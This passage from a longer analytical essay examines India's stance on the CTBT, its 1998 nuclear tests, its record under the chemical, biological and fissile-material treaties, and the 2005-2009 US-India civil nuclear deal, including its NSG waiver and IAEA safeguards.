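Under the May draft, the treaty could not take effect until 37 states that hosted certain monitoring stations or laboratories, including India, had ratified it. India withdrew its stations on 26 June, which would have removed it from the list and let the treaty take effect without it. Two days later, Ramaker replaced the list with one of 44 states that had nuclear reactors, which again included India. Gujral told Parliament that the new formulation had been "suddenly introduced" after India announced its decision. This is fair about the list of 44, but the May draft had also required India's ratification, and Ghose had warned on 20 June that India would accept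 no wording that affected its right to decide.

Britain, Russia and China insisted on the condition, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. Pakistan argued that countries could not be expected to give up testing while a rival kept the right to test. The United States, most of the European Union and most non-aligned members preferred a looser rule, because a rigid one would let any country on the list hold up the treaty. But by the summer, the United States did not want to reopen any part of the text.

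India argued that Article XIV denied it the right to consent to a treaty. Ramaker answered that the article placed no legal obligation on a state that stayed out, and Holum added that the other states also had a sovereign right to decide when their own treaty should take effect. They were correct on the law. India has never signed, and the treaty does not bind it. Shah's phrase "implied coercion" describes the problem better. If a treaty that nearly every government wants cannot take effect without India, India will come under pressure for as long as it refuses.

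India feared that the pressure might include sanctions. On 8 August the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, wrote to Gujral that the United States did not read the article that way. Gujral replied that a promise from one government could not settle the meaning of a multilateral text. He also pointed out that the supposedly final draft had changed in July to meet some of China's concerns about inspections. India had proposed copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed ratification by any 65 countries to enter into force, but the draft was not changed to meet India's concerns.

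Shah told the General Assembly on 9 September that India would have let the treaty go forward if it had not contained Article XIV. This is plausible, since withdrawing the monitoring stations would have let the treaty proceed. The article's sponsors meant it to draw India in, but it probably helped turn India's refusal into a block. It also gave India what Shah called "an unwanted veto" over the treaty's entry into force, which India still holds, as do the other listed countries that have not ratified.

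### Was India only protecting its weapons option?

On the day of Ghose's August speech, Ledogar called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (1996). India had come close to saying this itself in June, when Ghose told the conference that India could accept no restraint on its capability while other countries refused to eliminate their weapons.

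Later disclosures strengthened the American case. *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (Kampani 1998) draws on what Indian officials and scientists revealed after the 1998 tests. By their accounts, India had a secret arsenal by 1990, its scientists made the critical breakthrough in thermonuclear design only in the mid-1990s, and Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao authorised tests in the winter of 1995. India did not carry them out, and Mistry suggests that the threat of sanctions was part of the reason. So in the last months of the negotiations, India had advanced designs it had never tested. In August 1996 Shah assured reporters that India's opposition to the treaty implied no change in the testing moratorium it had kept since 1974, but Rao had already approved ending that moratorium once.

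In 2015 Ghose conceded much of this. She said India had clearly decided to build weapons before the talks began, that Rao was more likely "buying time" for a test, and that many atomic scientists opposed a ban in any form. She thought the fear of being "trapped" in a treaty that closed the option would have been a major element in the decision to withdraw. But she also called the lack of a serious disarmament commitment "perhaps the major reason" for India's objection.

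She led the delegation, but she inferred Rao's intentions and acknowledged that little about the internal advice is public. She was also speaking to Indian scientists seventeen years after the tests, when admitting an interest in weapons could do her no harm. Her two explanations are compatible if India would have given up the option to build weapons in exchange for real disarmament. Part of its elite may have been willing to do so. In a 1994 poll that Mistry cites, 57% favoured neither building weapons openly nor giving up the option, and 58% of that group would have given it up if the nuclear powers accepted a disarmament timetable. The nuclear powers never accepted one, so the government's willingness was not tested.

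Mistry puts more weight on domestic politics. As late as March 1996, India told the conference that it did not consider nuclear weapons essential to its security. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, campaigned in the April and May elections on exercising the nuclear option, and a weak minority coalition took office on 1 June. India first cited national security in its case against the treaty on 20 June. Its complaint about sovereignty, which drew the angriest reaction at home, followed in the summer. Mistry believes that India could have signed a treaty finished in 1994 or early 1995. Ghose, however, says that instructions to signal growing opposition came from the highest level in mid-1995. If she is right, India had begun to turn against the treaty well before the election campaign, and the election then hardened its language and left it less room to compromise.

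Ledogar was therefore probably right about what India wanted to protect, though "just" is an overstatement. India's motive also doesn't invalidate its objection about laboratories, since countries with long test records did keep an advantage under the treaty.

### The 1998 tests and the moratorium

The BJP returned to power in March 1998, and India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May. The government said it was responding to the threat from China and Pakistan. Kampani doubts this because relations with China had been improving and India had possessed a covert deterrent for years. He attributes the decision mainly to the BJP's ideology and electoral strategy, and to its alliance with weapons scientists and advocates of the bomb. His argument explains the timing of the tests better than it explains the weapons programme, which governments of other parties had built.

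The government said in its press statement of 13 May that the day's tests were meant to generate data for better computer simulation and to give India the ability to conduct subcritical experiments. Two years earlier, India had wanted the test ban treaty to prohibit both techniques.

India then softened towards the treaty. Immediately after the tests it offered to consider adhering to some of the CTBT's undertakings, and in September 1998 Prime Minister Vajpayee told the United Nations that India wanted to conclude talks on joining, to avoid delaying entry into force beyond September 1999. The text still allowed laboratory work, had no disarmament timetable and contained Article XIV, but India now had its own test data. This shift is the best evidence that the missing timetable had not been an absolute bar in 1996. Still, India did not sign, and the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in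 October 1999 removed much of the pressure to sign.

Instead India declared a voluntary moratorium. Jaswant Singh argued in his 1998 essay that by doing so it had already met the treaty's basic obligation. India has not tested since May 1998, but a moratorium is a weaker commitment than the treaty. A party to the CTBT that wants to test must first give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, whereas an Indian cabinet could end the moratorium immediately. The moratorium also doesn't require India to admit inspectors, and it doesn't help bring the treaty into force. India's previous moratorium lasted 24 years and ended less than two years after Shah had offered it as reassurance.

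The debate about testing revived in October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would resume tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, explained a few days later that the tests then planned would involve no nuclear explosion, which made them the kind India had complained about in 1996. There is little sign that this has changed India's stance, and in July 2026 it still had not signed the treaty. But that is weak evidence of what India would do if another country set off a nuclear explosion.

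### Equal wording and unequal effect

A ban worded the same for everyone can preserve a lead if the leaders have already gained what they needed from the banned activity and can continue their work by means that latecomers lack. The CTBT met both conditions. The 1963 treaty largely met them too, because it banned tests in the atmosphere after the superpowers had held many of them and could move underground. Ghose drew this parallel in August 1996. India still signed the 1963 treaty, when it had no bomb to test. The unequal effect gave India a reason to object, but India refused only when the ban would also have closed an option it wanted to keep. A limit on training compute could draw the same complaint if it took effect after the leading developers had trained their largest models.

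Countries can sometimes bargain over this kind of lead. Ghose reported in 2015 that, as she understood it, the United States had agreed to share data from non-explosive tests with China so that China would accept a ban that covered only explosions. She mentions no similar offer to India, which was then under nuclear sanctions.

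## Which arms control treaties has India accepted, and on what terms?

India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in September 1996, the same month the General Assembly voted on the test ban. It agreed to destroy any chemical weapons it had and to let foreign inspectors into military sites and private factories. India therefore did not oppose arms control or inspection in general, and the treaties it has joined help to identify which terms of the NPT and the CTBT it could not accept.

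### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC bans chemical weapons and requires members that have them to declare and destroy both the weapons and the plants that made them. It makes no exception for countries that had stockpiles first. Brahma Chellaney (2009), in *Chemical Weapons*, contrasts the treaty with the NPT on this point, though he criticizes how India handled it. India signed on 14 January 1993, the day after the treaty opened, and IDSA's *India Finishes Destruction of its CW Arsenal* counts India among the first 65 countries to ratify, the number needed for entry into force.

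India denied having any chemical weapons until 1997. In a 1992 agreement, India and Pakistan had each promised never to develop, produce or acquire them. But according to *India Chemical Overview*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, India declared 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, in 1997, after the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. Chellaney wrongly dates the declaration to 1996 and reports that it stunned even the Indian military.

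| Date | Share of the 1,044 tonnes destroyed |
|---|---|
| 1999 | More than 1% (about 10 tonnes) |
| November 2003 | 45% (about 470 tonnes), six months ahead of schedule |
| March 2006 | 53% (about 550 tonnes), including all filled shells |
| 16 March 2009 | 100% |

The percentages for the first three dates come from IDSA. The final date comes from *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010) by OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections. In December 2006 the treaty's members extended India's deadline from 2007 to 28 April 2009, and India finished six weeks early. Only Albania and South Korea finished before it. NACWC, the Indian office that administers the treaty, puts the total stockpile declared by all eight countries at 72,304 tonnes, and India's share was under 2%.

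OPCW inspectors stay at a destruction plant for as long as it operates. They watch the work directly or through instruments, read the plant's documents and have samples analysed to confirm which agent is being destroyed. The inspectors left India at the end of March 2009, after checking that it had also demolished its last production plant, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2009).

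### Inspections of the chemical industry

Since 2009 the inspectors' work in India has been in the civilian chemical industry. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their closest precursors, Schedule 2 covers other precursors with limited industrial uses, and Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Plants that make other organic chemicals are a fourth group. For most plants, inspection depends on whether the annual quantity of a chemical exceeds a threshold. The threshold is between 10 kilograms and 10 tonnes for Schedule 2, depending on the chemical, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3 and the fourth group. These thresholds are the same in every member country.

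NACWC's *Verification* lists 393 industry inspections in India under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997 and November 2024. The annual number rose from one in 1997 to a peak of 27 in 2013. The Indian government may get as little as 24 hours' notice for a Schedule 1 site and 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site, where inspectors can spend up to 96 hours checking production, purchase and sales records. Refusing or delaying inspectors is an offence under Indian law. In 2009, six countries, including India, received more than half of all industry inspections under the treaty.

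India has not tried to reduce the number of inspections. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kumar Tuhin* (2025), its representative welcomed a decision to raise the worldwide total to 241 a year by 2027, the level before the pandemic, but he objected to how the OPCW might choose which Schedule 2 plants to revisit. Earlier that year, in *National Statement of India* (2025), Tuhin had opposed any method of scoring risk that favoured large automated plants over small plants making several products, because emerging economies have more of the latter. He also wanted any change to require consensus among members. India accepts a threshold that applies to every member, but it bargains over how officials measure risk at plants above that threshold.

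### How far the chemical case goes

The CWC is good evidence that India can tolerate intrusive inspection, but the weapons it gave up were of little use to it, and the military sites it opened were ones it had agreed to close. According to IDSA, less than 2% of the mustard agent was in artillery shells and the rest was in bulk containers. Chellaney describes the stock as mostly shells, but also considers it militarily insignificant and says India had never made it part of its defence strategy. India also had a secret nuclear arsenal by then.

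India ratified the CWC before both China and Pakistan, which counts against the simple explanation that it refuses nuclear treaties because it will not disarm before its rivals do. Chellaney thinks ratifying first was a mistake. He suspects that both countries had chemical weapons they never declared, and he complains that India paid for the inspectors, spent several times more on destroying its weapons than on making them, and gained no influence in The Hague. By 2009 it was also clear that the United States would miss its final deadline by years, but India stayed in the treaty and kept to its terms.

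India's cooperation has had limits. India was open with the inspectors, but NTI's *India Chemical Facilities* reports that details of the stockpile and production plants remain confidential. In June 2018 India voted against a British-backed proposal to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks. According to the Indian news site Firstpost, India objected to incomplete consultation and wanted any such power to stay strictly within the treaty. The treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. No member had used this power by 2009, when India finished destroying its stock, so the destruction programme did not show how India would react to a demand to see a military site it had not declared.

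### The 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention

India joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty in the year it opened, although China had rejected it. The treaty has no inspectors, and it left India free to test underground, as India did in 1974 and 1998.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which India ratified in 1974, bans biological weapons for all members but has no inspectors. Talks on adding a verification system collapsed in 2001. India wants one, and in *Remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar* (2025), its foreign minister listed the lack of any compliance system among the treaty's main gaps.

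India gave its terms to the members' working group in August 2025, in a *Statement by India on Compliance and Verification* (2025). It said that verification must be legally binding and apply equally to all members, and that Article VI of the BWC fails this test and would need amendment. Under that article, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The inequality India had in mind is probably the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members block an investigation of itself. India also questioned whether lists and thresholds, the basis of chemical weapons inspections, would work for biology.

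A year later India asked for the words "equal and non-discriminatory" in the draft text, while the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Inspections would place a real burden on India, which by Jaishankar's figures makes 60% of the world's vaccines and has nearly 11,000 biotechnology start-ups. But the working group decides by consensus and agreement is still distant, so asking for inspections has had no downside for India so far.

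### A treaty on fissile material

India also supports a treaty that would stop countries from producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Bhandari (2018), in *Statement by India on the Scope of an FMCT*, set out what India wants from it:

- It bans future production only.
- Its duties apply without discrimination to all the states they affect, and not to one region.
- It provides for effective international verification.
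- It allows production of fuel for civil reactors and for naval propulsion.
- The Conference on Disarmament negotiates it.

The proposed treaty would leave existing stocks untouched. The United States and Russia have by far the largest, so it would preserve their lead, much like the test ban India rejected in 1996. This time, however, India does not demand a disarmament timetable, and Bhandari called the treaty "a non-proliferation measure" that would give later disarmament a baseline.

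India's own position most likely explains the difference. It already has a stock of fissile material and can add to it until a treaty takes effect. The ban would mainly affect countries that make fissile material outside IAEA safeguards, which would put India in the same class as the nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan has long blocked the talks, arguing that a ban on future production alone would make its disadvantage against India permanent. India made a very similar argument about test data in 1996, when it was the country at a disadvantage. India repeated its support for the treaty in February 2026, but negotiations have never started, so it has not yet had to accept an actual text.

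### The IAEA Board and the first dispute over safeguards

The IAEA's founding Statute declares the "sovereign equality of all its members" but reserves seats for the most technologically advanced of them on the Board of Governors, which runs the agency between its annual conferences. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no country among the ten, the Board also designates that region's most advanced member. The full membership elects the rest of the Board.

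India helped write the first version of this rule in 1956, as one of twelve countries that revised an American draft of the Statute. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) reconstructs the talks from the agency's archives. The American draft reserved ten of the sixteen Board seats for the leading contributors and producers. India's delegate said a few industrial countries would dominate such a Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India was the first delegation to propose the eight regions, including South Asia, where it was easily the most advanced country. The negotiators adopted the list with small changes.

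India has had a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors from the beginning, though Mayhew does not suggest that India drew the map to win one. The Embassy of India in Vienna describes India as a "designated Member" since the agency's inception, and the IAEA's *Country Factsheets* lists India's time on the Board as "Permanently". Legally, the Board has to designate India again every year, and it continued to do so after the 1974 test, while many of the governments on the Board were cutting off nuclear trade with India.

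A country can rise in this ranking by developing its industry, whereas the NPT's 1967 cut-off fixes its status. Members can also enlarge the top group, as they did in 1984 to make room for China. India accepted the rule, so it does not object to every ranking by capability. But a Board seat brings influence and hardly any duties, so India's acceptance is weak evidence that it would accept a ranking that put heavier duties on it.

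India objected to inspection rules that treated countries unequally. In a 1960 note to the United States, held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, it refused to support the IAEA's first safeguards system. The system applied only to countries that received nuclear help, so India argued that it controlled the less industrialised countries and left the advanced ones free. Countries that had recently escaped colonial rule feared that outside inspection of their power supply would cost them their independence, and they could be reassured only if the great powers submitted to the same system.

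Until a universal system of controls existed, India would accept safeguards on supplies of special fissionable material, the kind that can fuel a bomb, above certain quantities, but it opposed them on reactors and natural uranium. It argued that a country cannot make a weapon from equipment alone, and that one advanced enough to make a weapon could build its own reactors anyway. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, made the same distinction when India was buying a power station, but the British official he spoke to insisted on safeguards for both, according to the summary of a British file, *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023).

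India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, exposed the weakness in this argument. The demand for equal treatment is a better guide to India's later conduct. More than three decades after the note, India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which put American and Russian stockpiles under the same inspectors as its own.

### Unequal duties that favour India

India has readily joined environmental treaties that give it lighter duties as a developing country. The 1992 UN climate convention sets the goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels only for developed countries it lists by name, and India is not on the list. India joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, after the members had agreed to give developing countries money as well as the ten extra years they already had to comply.

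India obtained still better terms in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that strongly warm the climate. Developed countries began cutting their use in 2019. China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, but India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and several Gulf states have until 2028. India's group must reach its final cut of 85% by 2047.

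The list in the climate convention resembles a fixed-class tier, since a country's later growth does not move it on to the list. India has defended this arrangement for decades, so one cannot say that it opposes fixed lists as such. Its position may still be consistent with its attack on the NPT, because rich countries caused most of the early emissions and can better afford to cut them, whereas a nuclear test before 1967 gives a country no comparable moral claim to keep its bombs.

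### Accepted and refused treaties compared

The table also lists two treaties that treat all members alike and that India has refused: the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. India stays out of the Mine Ban Treaty because it wants landmines to defend its long land borders.

| Treaty | Same rule for all? | Existing lead preserved? | India's own class | Type of inspection |
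|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | | | | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Same as others | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No | Same as others | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | No | Same as others | Continuous at destruction plants, routine in industry |
| IAEA Statute (Board seats) | No | Yes | Favoured | None tied to the seat |
| UN climate convention | No | No | Lighter duties | National reports |
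| Montreal Protocol and Kigali Amendment | No | No | Lighter duties | National reports |
| **Supported but not negotiated** | | | | |
| Fissile material treaty | Yes | Yes | Same as nuclear-weapon states | India asks for international verification |
| **Refused** | | | | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Yes | Lower | Full-scope safeguards |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Yes | Same as others | Monitoring network, on-site inspection on request |
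| Mine Ban Treaty | Yes | No | Same as others | National reports, fact-finding missions |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Yes | No | Same as others | Verified disarmament, then full-scope safeguards |

India's most frequent public argument, that rules should be the same for everyone, is the worst guide to which treaties it accepted. Half of the six treaties it accepted have different rules for different countries, while three of the four it refused have the same rules for all. The type of inspection is only a slightly better guide, since India accepted the CWC, which has intrusive inspections, and refused the Mine Ban Treaty, which relies mostly on national reports. The NPT and the CTBT, which India refused, preserve the lead of countries that were already ahead, and the chemical and biological conventions, which it accepted, do not. But India also accepted the 1963 test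 ban and the IAEA Board rule, which both favoured countries that were ahead.

Of the four features, the class a treaty would put India in is the best guide to whether India joined. Only one treaty in the table would have put India in a lower class than other members, and India refused it. This feature doesn't explain the other three refusals, where India would have had the same status as everyone else. Counting India as in a lower class because it lacked test data would explain why it refused the CTBT, but not why it signed the 1963 treaty.

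Unlike the chemical and biological conventions, each of those three treaties would have taken away a weapon India wanted to keep, or the option of one. This factor and India's own class together account for all ten decisions. But ten is a small number, and the explanation can become circular if the only evidence that India valued a weapon is its refusal to give it up. The CTBT is the case least open to this objection, because Rao's government had authorised nuclear tests during the negotiations.

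## How did India gain nuclear trade without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The United States led the embargo on India after the 1974 test and, three decades later, the effort to lift it. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a deal. Bush would ask Congress to change American law, and other supplier countries to change their rules, so that India could buy reactors and uranium abroad. India would keep its weapons and stay outside the NPT, but it would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards.

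President Clinton had also considered nuclear trade with India, but only as an eventual reward for major non-proliferation steps. President Bush wanted India as a strategic partner and dropped most of those conditions. Levine, who worked on the legislation as a Senate staff member, writes that a few senior officials negotiated for months without telling the rest of the bureaucracy. He says that a government so committed to one outcome may have to concede most other points, and the texts that followed support his view.

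Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2005 | Bush and Singh issue their joint statement |
| March 2006 | The two governments agree which Indian reactors will come under safeguards |
| 18 December 2006 | Bush signs the Hyde Act, which lets a president exempt India from parts of American nuclear export law |
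| 27 July 2007 | The two governments announce that they have agreed the text of a bilateral trade agreement |
| 1 August 2008 | The IAEA Board approves a safeguards agreement written for India |
| 6 September 2008 | The NSG grants its waiver |
| 8 October 2008 | Bush signs the law approving the bilateral agreement, which takes effect on 6 December |
| 3 March 2009 | The IAEA Board approves India's Additional Protocol |

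### Fourteen of twenty-two reactors

India's separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006), offered safeguards on 14 of the 22 power reactors that India was then running or building. Six of the 14 were imported. The other eight were Indian-built, so no foreign supplier had a claim to inspect them. By the plan's figures, the share of the 22 reactors' generating capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65% by 2014.

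India alone decided which plants counted as civil. Its main test was whether inspections would harm national security, and it excluded from inspection even plants that did no military work if they stood on a larger site of strategic importance. In its plan, India also listed nine research institutes as civil, including a cancer centre and an institute of mathematics, but acknowledged that they were "safeguards-irrelevant".

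The eight reactors that India held back kept supplying the public grid, but they could also serve the weapons programme. Anil Kakodkar, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, told a journalist in 2006 that India needed plutonium from power reactors for strategic purposes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014) estimates that the eight could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. India also excluded its two fast breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more fuel than they consume. The larger could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

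The plan therefore left India with more than two groups of plants. Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, identify three: civil plants under safeguards, civil plants without safeguards, and military plants. They warn that some civil plants may add to India's stock of unsafeguarded material usable in weapons.

India made one concession on the military side by agreeing to close CIRUS, the research reactor that produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. It shut the reactor down at the end of 2010.

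### What Congress required

The Hyde Act let the president waive the American requirement for full-scope safeguards once he certified that seven conditions were met. India had to produce a credible separation plan, obtain the IAEA Board's approval for a safeguards agreement and make substantial progress on an Additional Protocol. It also had to support a fissile material treaty, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and adhere to the export control regimes. Finally, the NSG had to agree by consensus, so any member could block American nuclear trade with India.

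In the bilateral agreement, the United States consented in advance to India reprocessing spent American-supplied fuel, which means chemically separating out its plutonium and uranium. India had to build a new plant for this and put it under safeguards.

India and the United States disagreed about what would happen if India tested another nuclear weapon. The separation plan recorded an American promise to help India build up a lifetime reserve of reactor fuel and, if supplies were disrupted, to work with friendly countries to restore them. In January 2008 the Bush administration told a House committee that these assurances were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a test. It asked the committee to keep the answers private, but the chairman, Howard Berman, released them on 2 September, two days before the NSG met to decide on India. Singh's opponents accused him of misleading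 the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2008), an American research institute, argued that because the two governments read the assurances differently, the NSG should explicitly rule out supplies after a test.

### The fight in India

Singh led a minority government that depended on the Left Front, a group of communist and other leftist parties that opposed close ties with Washington. The nuclear scientists and the right-wing opposition worried more about the weapons programme. Eleven days after the joint statement, Singh assured Parliament that India would not discuss its strategic programme with any foreign government, and that no shortage of material would limit it. American negotiators then had to move towards his position. In the book that Levine reviews, Mistry argues that domestic politics prevented Singh from making further concessions.

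An Indian government can conclude an international agreement without a vote in Parliament, but it needs a majority there to stay in office. The Left Front threatened to withdraw its support if talks with the IAEA went ahead, and Singh held back for months. In November 2007 the Left Front let the talks begin on the understanding that the government would bring the draft to a joint committee before going to the IAEA Board. The government never brought it to the committee, and on 9 July 2008 the IAEA circulated the text to the Board at India's request. Four Left parties withdrew their support for the coalition the same day.

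Singh narrowly won a confidence vote on 22 July because a regional group, the Samajwadi Party, switched to his side. Its main motive was electoral rather than nuclear policy, as it needed the Congress party's help in Uttar Pradesh elections. The government made the switch easier by promising to keep close relations with Iran, which mattered to the party's Shia voters. The BJP also opposed the deal and said it would try to renegotiate it. Singh's coalition was re-elected in 2009 with a stronger position.

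The deal nearly brought down Singh's government, even though it left India's arsenal alone and lifted an embargo that every Indian government had resented. Singh's critics feared it would make India dependent on the United States and limit future nuclear tests. An Indian government that accepts foreign conditions on a strategic technology therefore has to expect opposition at home, even when the terms are generous.

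### Safeguards on a list that India writes

India's new safeguards were not full-scope. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), circulated as INFCIRC/754, covers only the facilities listed in its annex, imported items that a supplier requires India to safeguard, and whatever India makes with either. The annex was a blank table when the two sides signed the agreement in February 2009. India adds facilities "on the basis of its sole determination", and the agreement applies to each one from the day the IAEA receives India's notice. A plant outside the annex comes under safeguards only while it handles safeguarded items. The IAEA must avoid interfering with anything that India has developed independently of the agreement.

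However, India has less freedom to end safeguards than it had to accept them. Safeguards on a listed facility end only when India and the IAEA jointly decide that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on every item, or until both parties agree to end it. If India breaks the terms, the IAEA Board can demand a remedy and then take further measures under the IAEA Statute.

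The preamble to the safeguards agreement raised doubts about whether the safeguards were permanent, because it allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign fuel stops arriving. India did not define the phrase, and Kakodkar explained it as "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics said India could use it to withdraw reactors from inspection if it conducted a nuclear test and suppliers cut off its fuel. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, replied that the specific articles on termination override general wording. The State Department reported that India itself regarded the safeguards as perpetual for the purposes of the bilateral agreement. ElBaradei's reading is the better one, because no operative article gives India a right to withdraw unilaterally, but it has not been tested in a crisis.

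### Three days in Vienna

India's waiver needed the consent of all 45 governments then in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An American draft from 2006 would have allowed a member to sell to India only if that member was satisfied that India was still meeting all its commitments. In August 2008, after consulting New Delhi, the United States replaced this condition with a promise that members would stay in contact. Members did not reach agreement at a first meeting on 21 and 22 August, and they met again on 4 September.

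Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted trade to stop if India conducted a nuclear test, and they wanted a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption, free of such conditions. According to a wire report in the Southeast Missourian, more than a dozen countries, including China and Japan, at first tried to block approval. China avoided publicity, but the arms control analyst Lewis (2008) wrote that it apparently worked against the waiver behind the scenes until Bush intervened directly with President Hu Jintao.

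By the third day only Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were holding out. Several governments later credited a statement of 5 September by Pranab Mukherjee, again India's foreign minister, with persuading them to agree. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) opens with India's commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons on non-discriminatory terms. It also reaffirms the test moratorium but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, makes no new promises. On 4 September, Manish Tewari, then a spokesman for the Congress party, had said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if the national interest required it.

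The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/734, lists the commitments India had "voluntarily" made. The right-hand column of this table shows what India remained free to do despite each commitment. The table also draws on the separation plan and the safeguards agreement.

| India promised | India kept |
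|---|---|
| To separate its civil plants in phases and declare them to the IAEA | Eight power reactors, its fast breeders, enrichment plants, most reprocessing and its naval reactor work, all without permanent safeguards |
| To put the civil plants under safeguards | The sole right to decide which present and future plants are civil |
| To sign an Additional Protocol for civil plants | The right to negotiate what that protocol contained |
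| Not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | Its own enrichment and reprocessing, including for weapons |
| To match its export controls to the NSG's lists and guidelines | Control over licensing, through its own law |
| To continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | The legal freedom to test |
| To work towards a fissile material treaty | The freedom to make more material until such a treaty takes effect |

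In return, NSG members may sell India reactors, fuel and related dual-use goods for use in safeguarded civil plants. The waiver is based on India's promises but sets no automatic penalty for breaking them. If a member thinks circumstances require it, the group meets and acts under a paragraph of its guidelines that mentions nuclear explosions and allows a halt to supplies. Because the group decides by consensus, a single member friendly to India could block a halt.

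New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" after an Indian nuclear test, and Ireland and Japan made similar statements. These declarations show what those governments would want, but they do not bind France or Russia. Japan later put the condition into its own 2016 nuclear agreement with India, which ends if India tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016).

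The waiver did not change India's classification under the NPT, but it gave India greater access to nuclear trade, and each supplier could now decide what to sell it. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, called the waiver the end of the "technology denial regime" and a recognition of India's status as a state with advanced nuclear technology. But a diplomat in Vienna told Reuters that "complete silence" followed the decision, and that many of those present felt the Americans had pressed them into it.

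The Hyde Act gave Congress 30 days of continuous session to consider the bilateral agreement, but congressional leaders waived the waiting period. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13. Berman had agreed to speed the agreement through the House after Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice promised to seek an NSG ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT.

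### The narrow Additional Protocol

The IAEA drew up its Model Additional Protocol after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s. Ordinary safeguards check the material a country has declared, so the protocol adds measures meant to uncover what it has not. It requires reports on the country's whole nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more sites and take environmental samples. The model contains 30 specific reporting duties.

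India's additional protocol omits almost all of the usual measures. Under it, India reports on nuclear exports, gives inspectors multiple-entry visas, and lets monitoring devices in safeguarded plants transmit data to the IAEA. Crail's *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* lists what is missing: reports on fuel-cycle research, imports, and uranium mining; visits to undeclared sites; and environmental sampling. The protocol also must not hinder any activity outside the safeguards agreement.

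India's Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is narrower than those of the nuclear-weapon states, which are shortened versions of the agency's model. The United States accepted most of the model but added a national security exclusion. Russia and China accepted much less, but they report on domestic sites that process material for non-nuclear-weapon states, and India does not. Arms Control Law's *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* (2014) quotes a February 2009 US diplomatic cable that described the Russian and Chinese protocols as the weakest among the nuclear-weapon states and India's as weaker still. According to the cable, IAEA officials thought India's protocol set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil.

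India had prepared for lighter inspections in the 1990s, when the IAEA was negotiating the Model Additional Protocol. The IAEA's Board allowed nuclear-weapon states to choose which of the protocol's measures to accept. *India and the Additional Protocol* (Varadarajan, 2009) reports that an Indian delegate introduced the wording that extended the same choice to "other states", meaning those outside the NPT. Varadarajan admired the result and wrote that India had reduced the protocol's intrusiveness until it imposed "virtually no burden". India thus secured the kind of lighter inspections that it had attacked the NPT for giving to some countries.

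The timing also helped India, because the NSG granted the waiver before the promised Additional Protocol existed. India told the IAEA in September 2008 which measures it would accept, and the IAEA's Board did not see a text until the following February. The protocol took effect on 25 July 2014, nearly six years after the waiver, according to the IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014).

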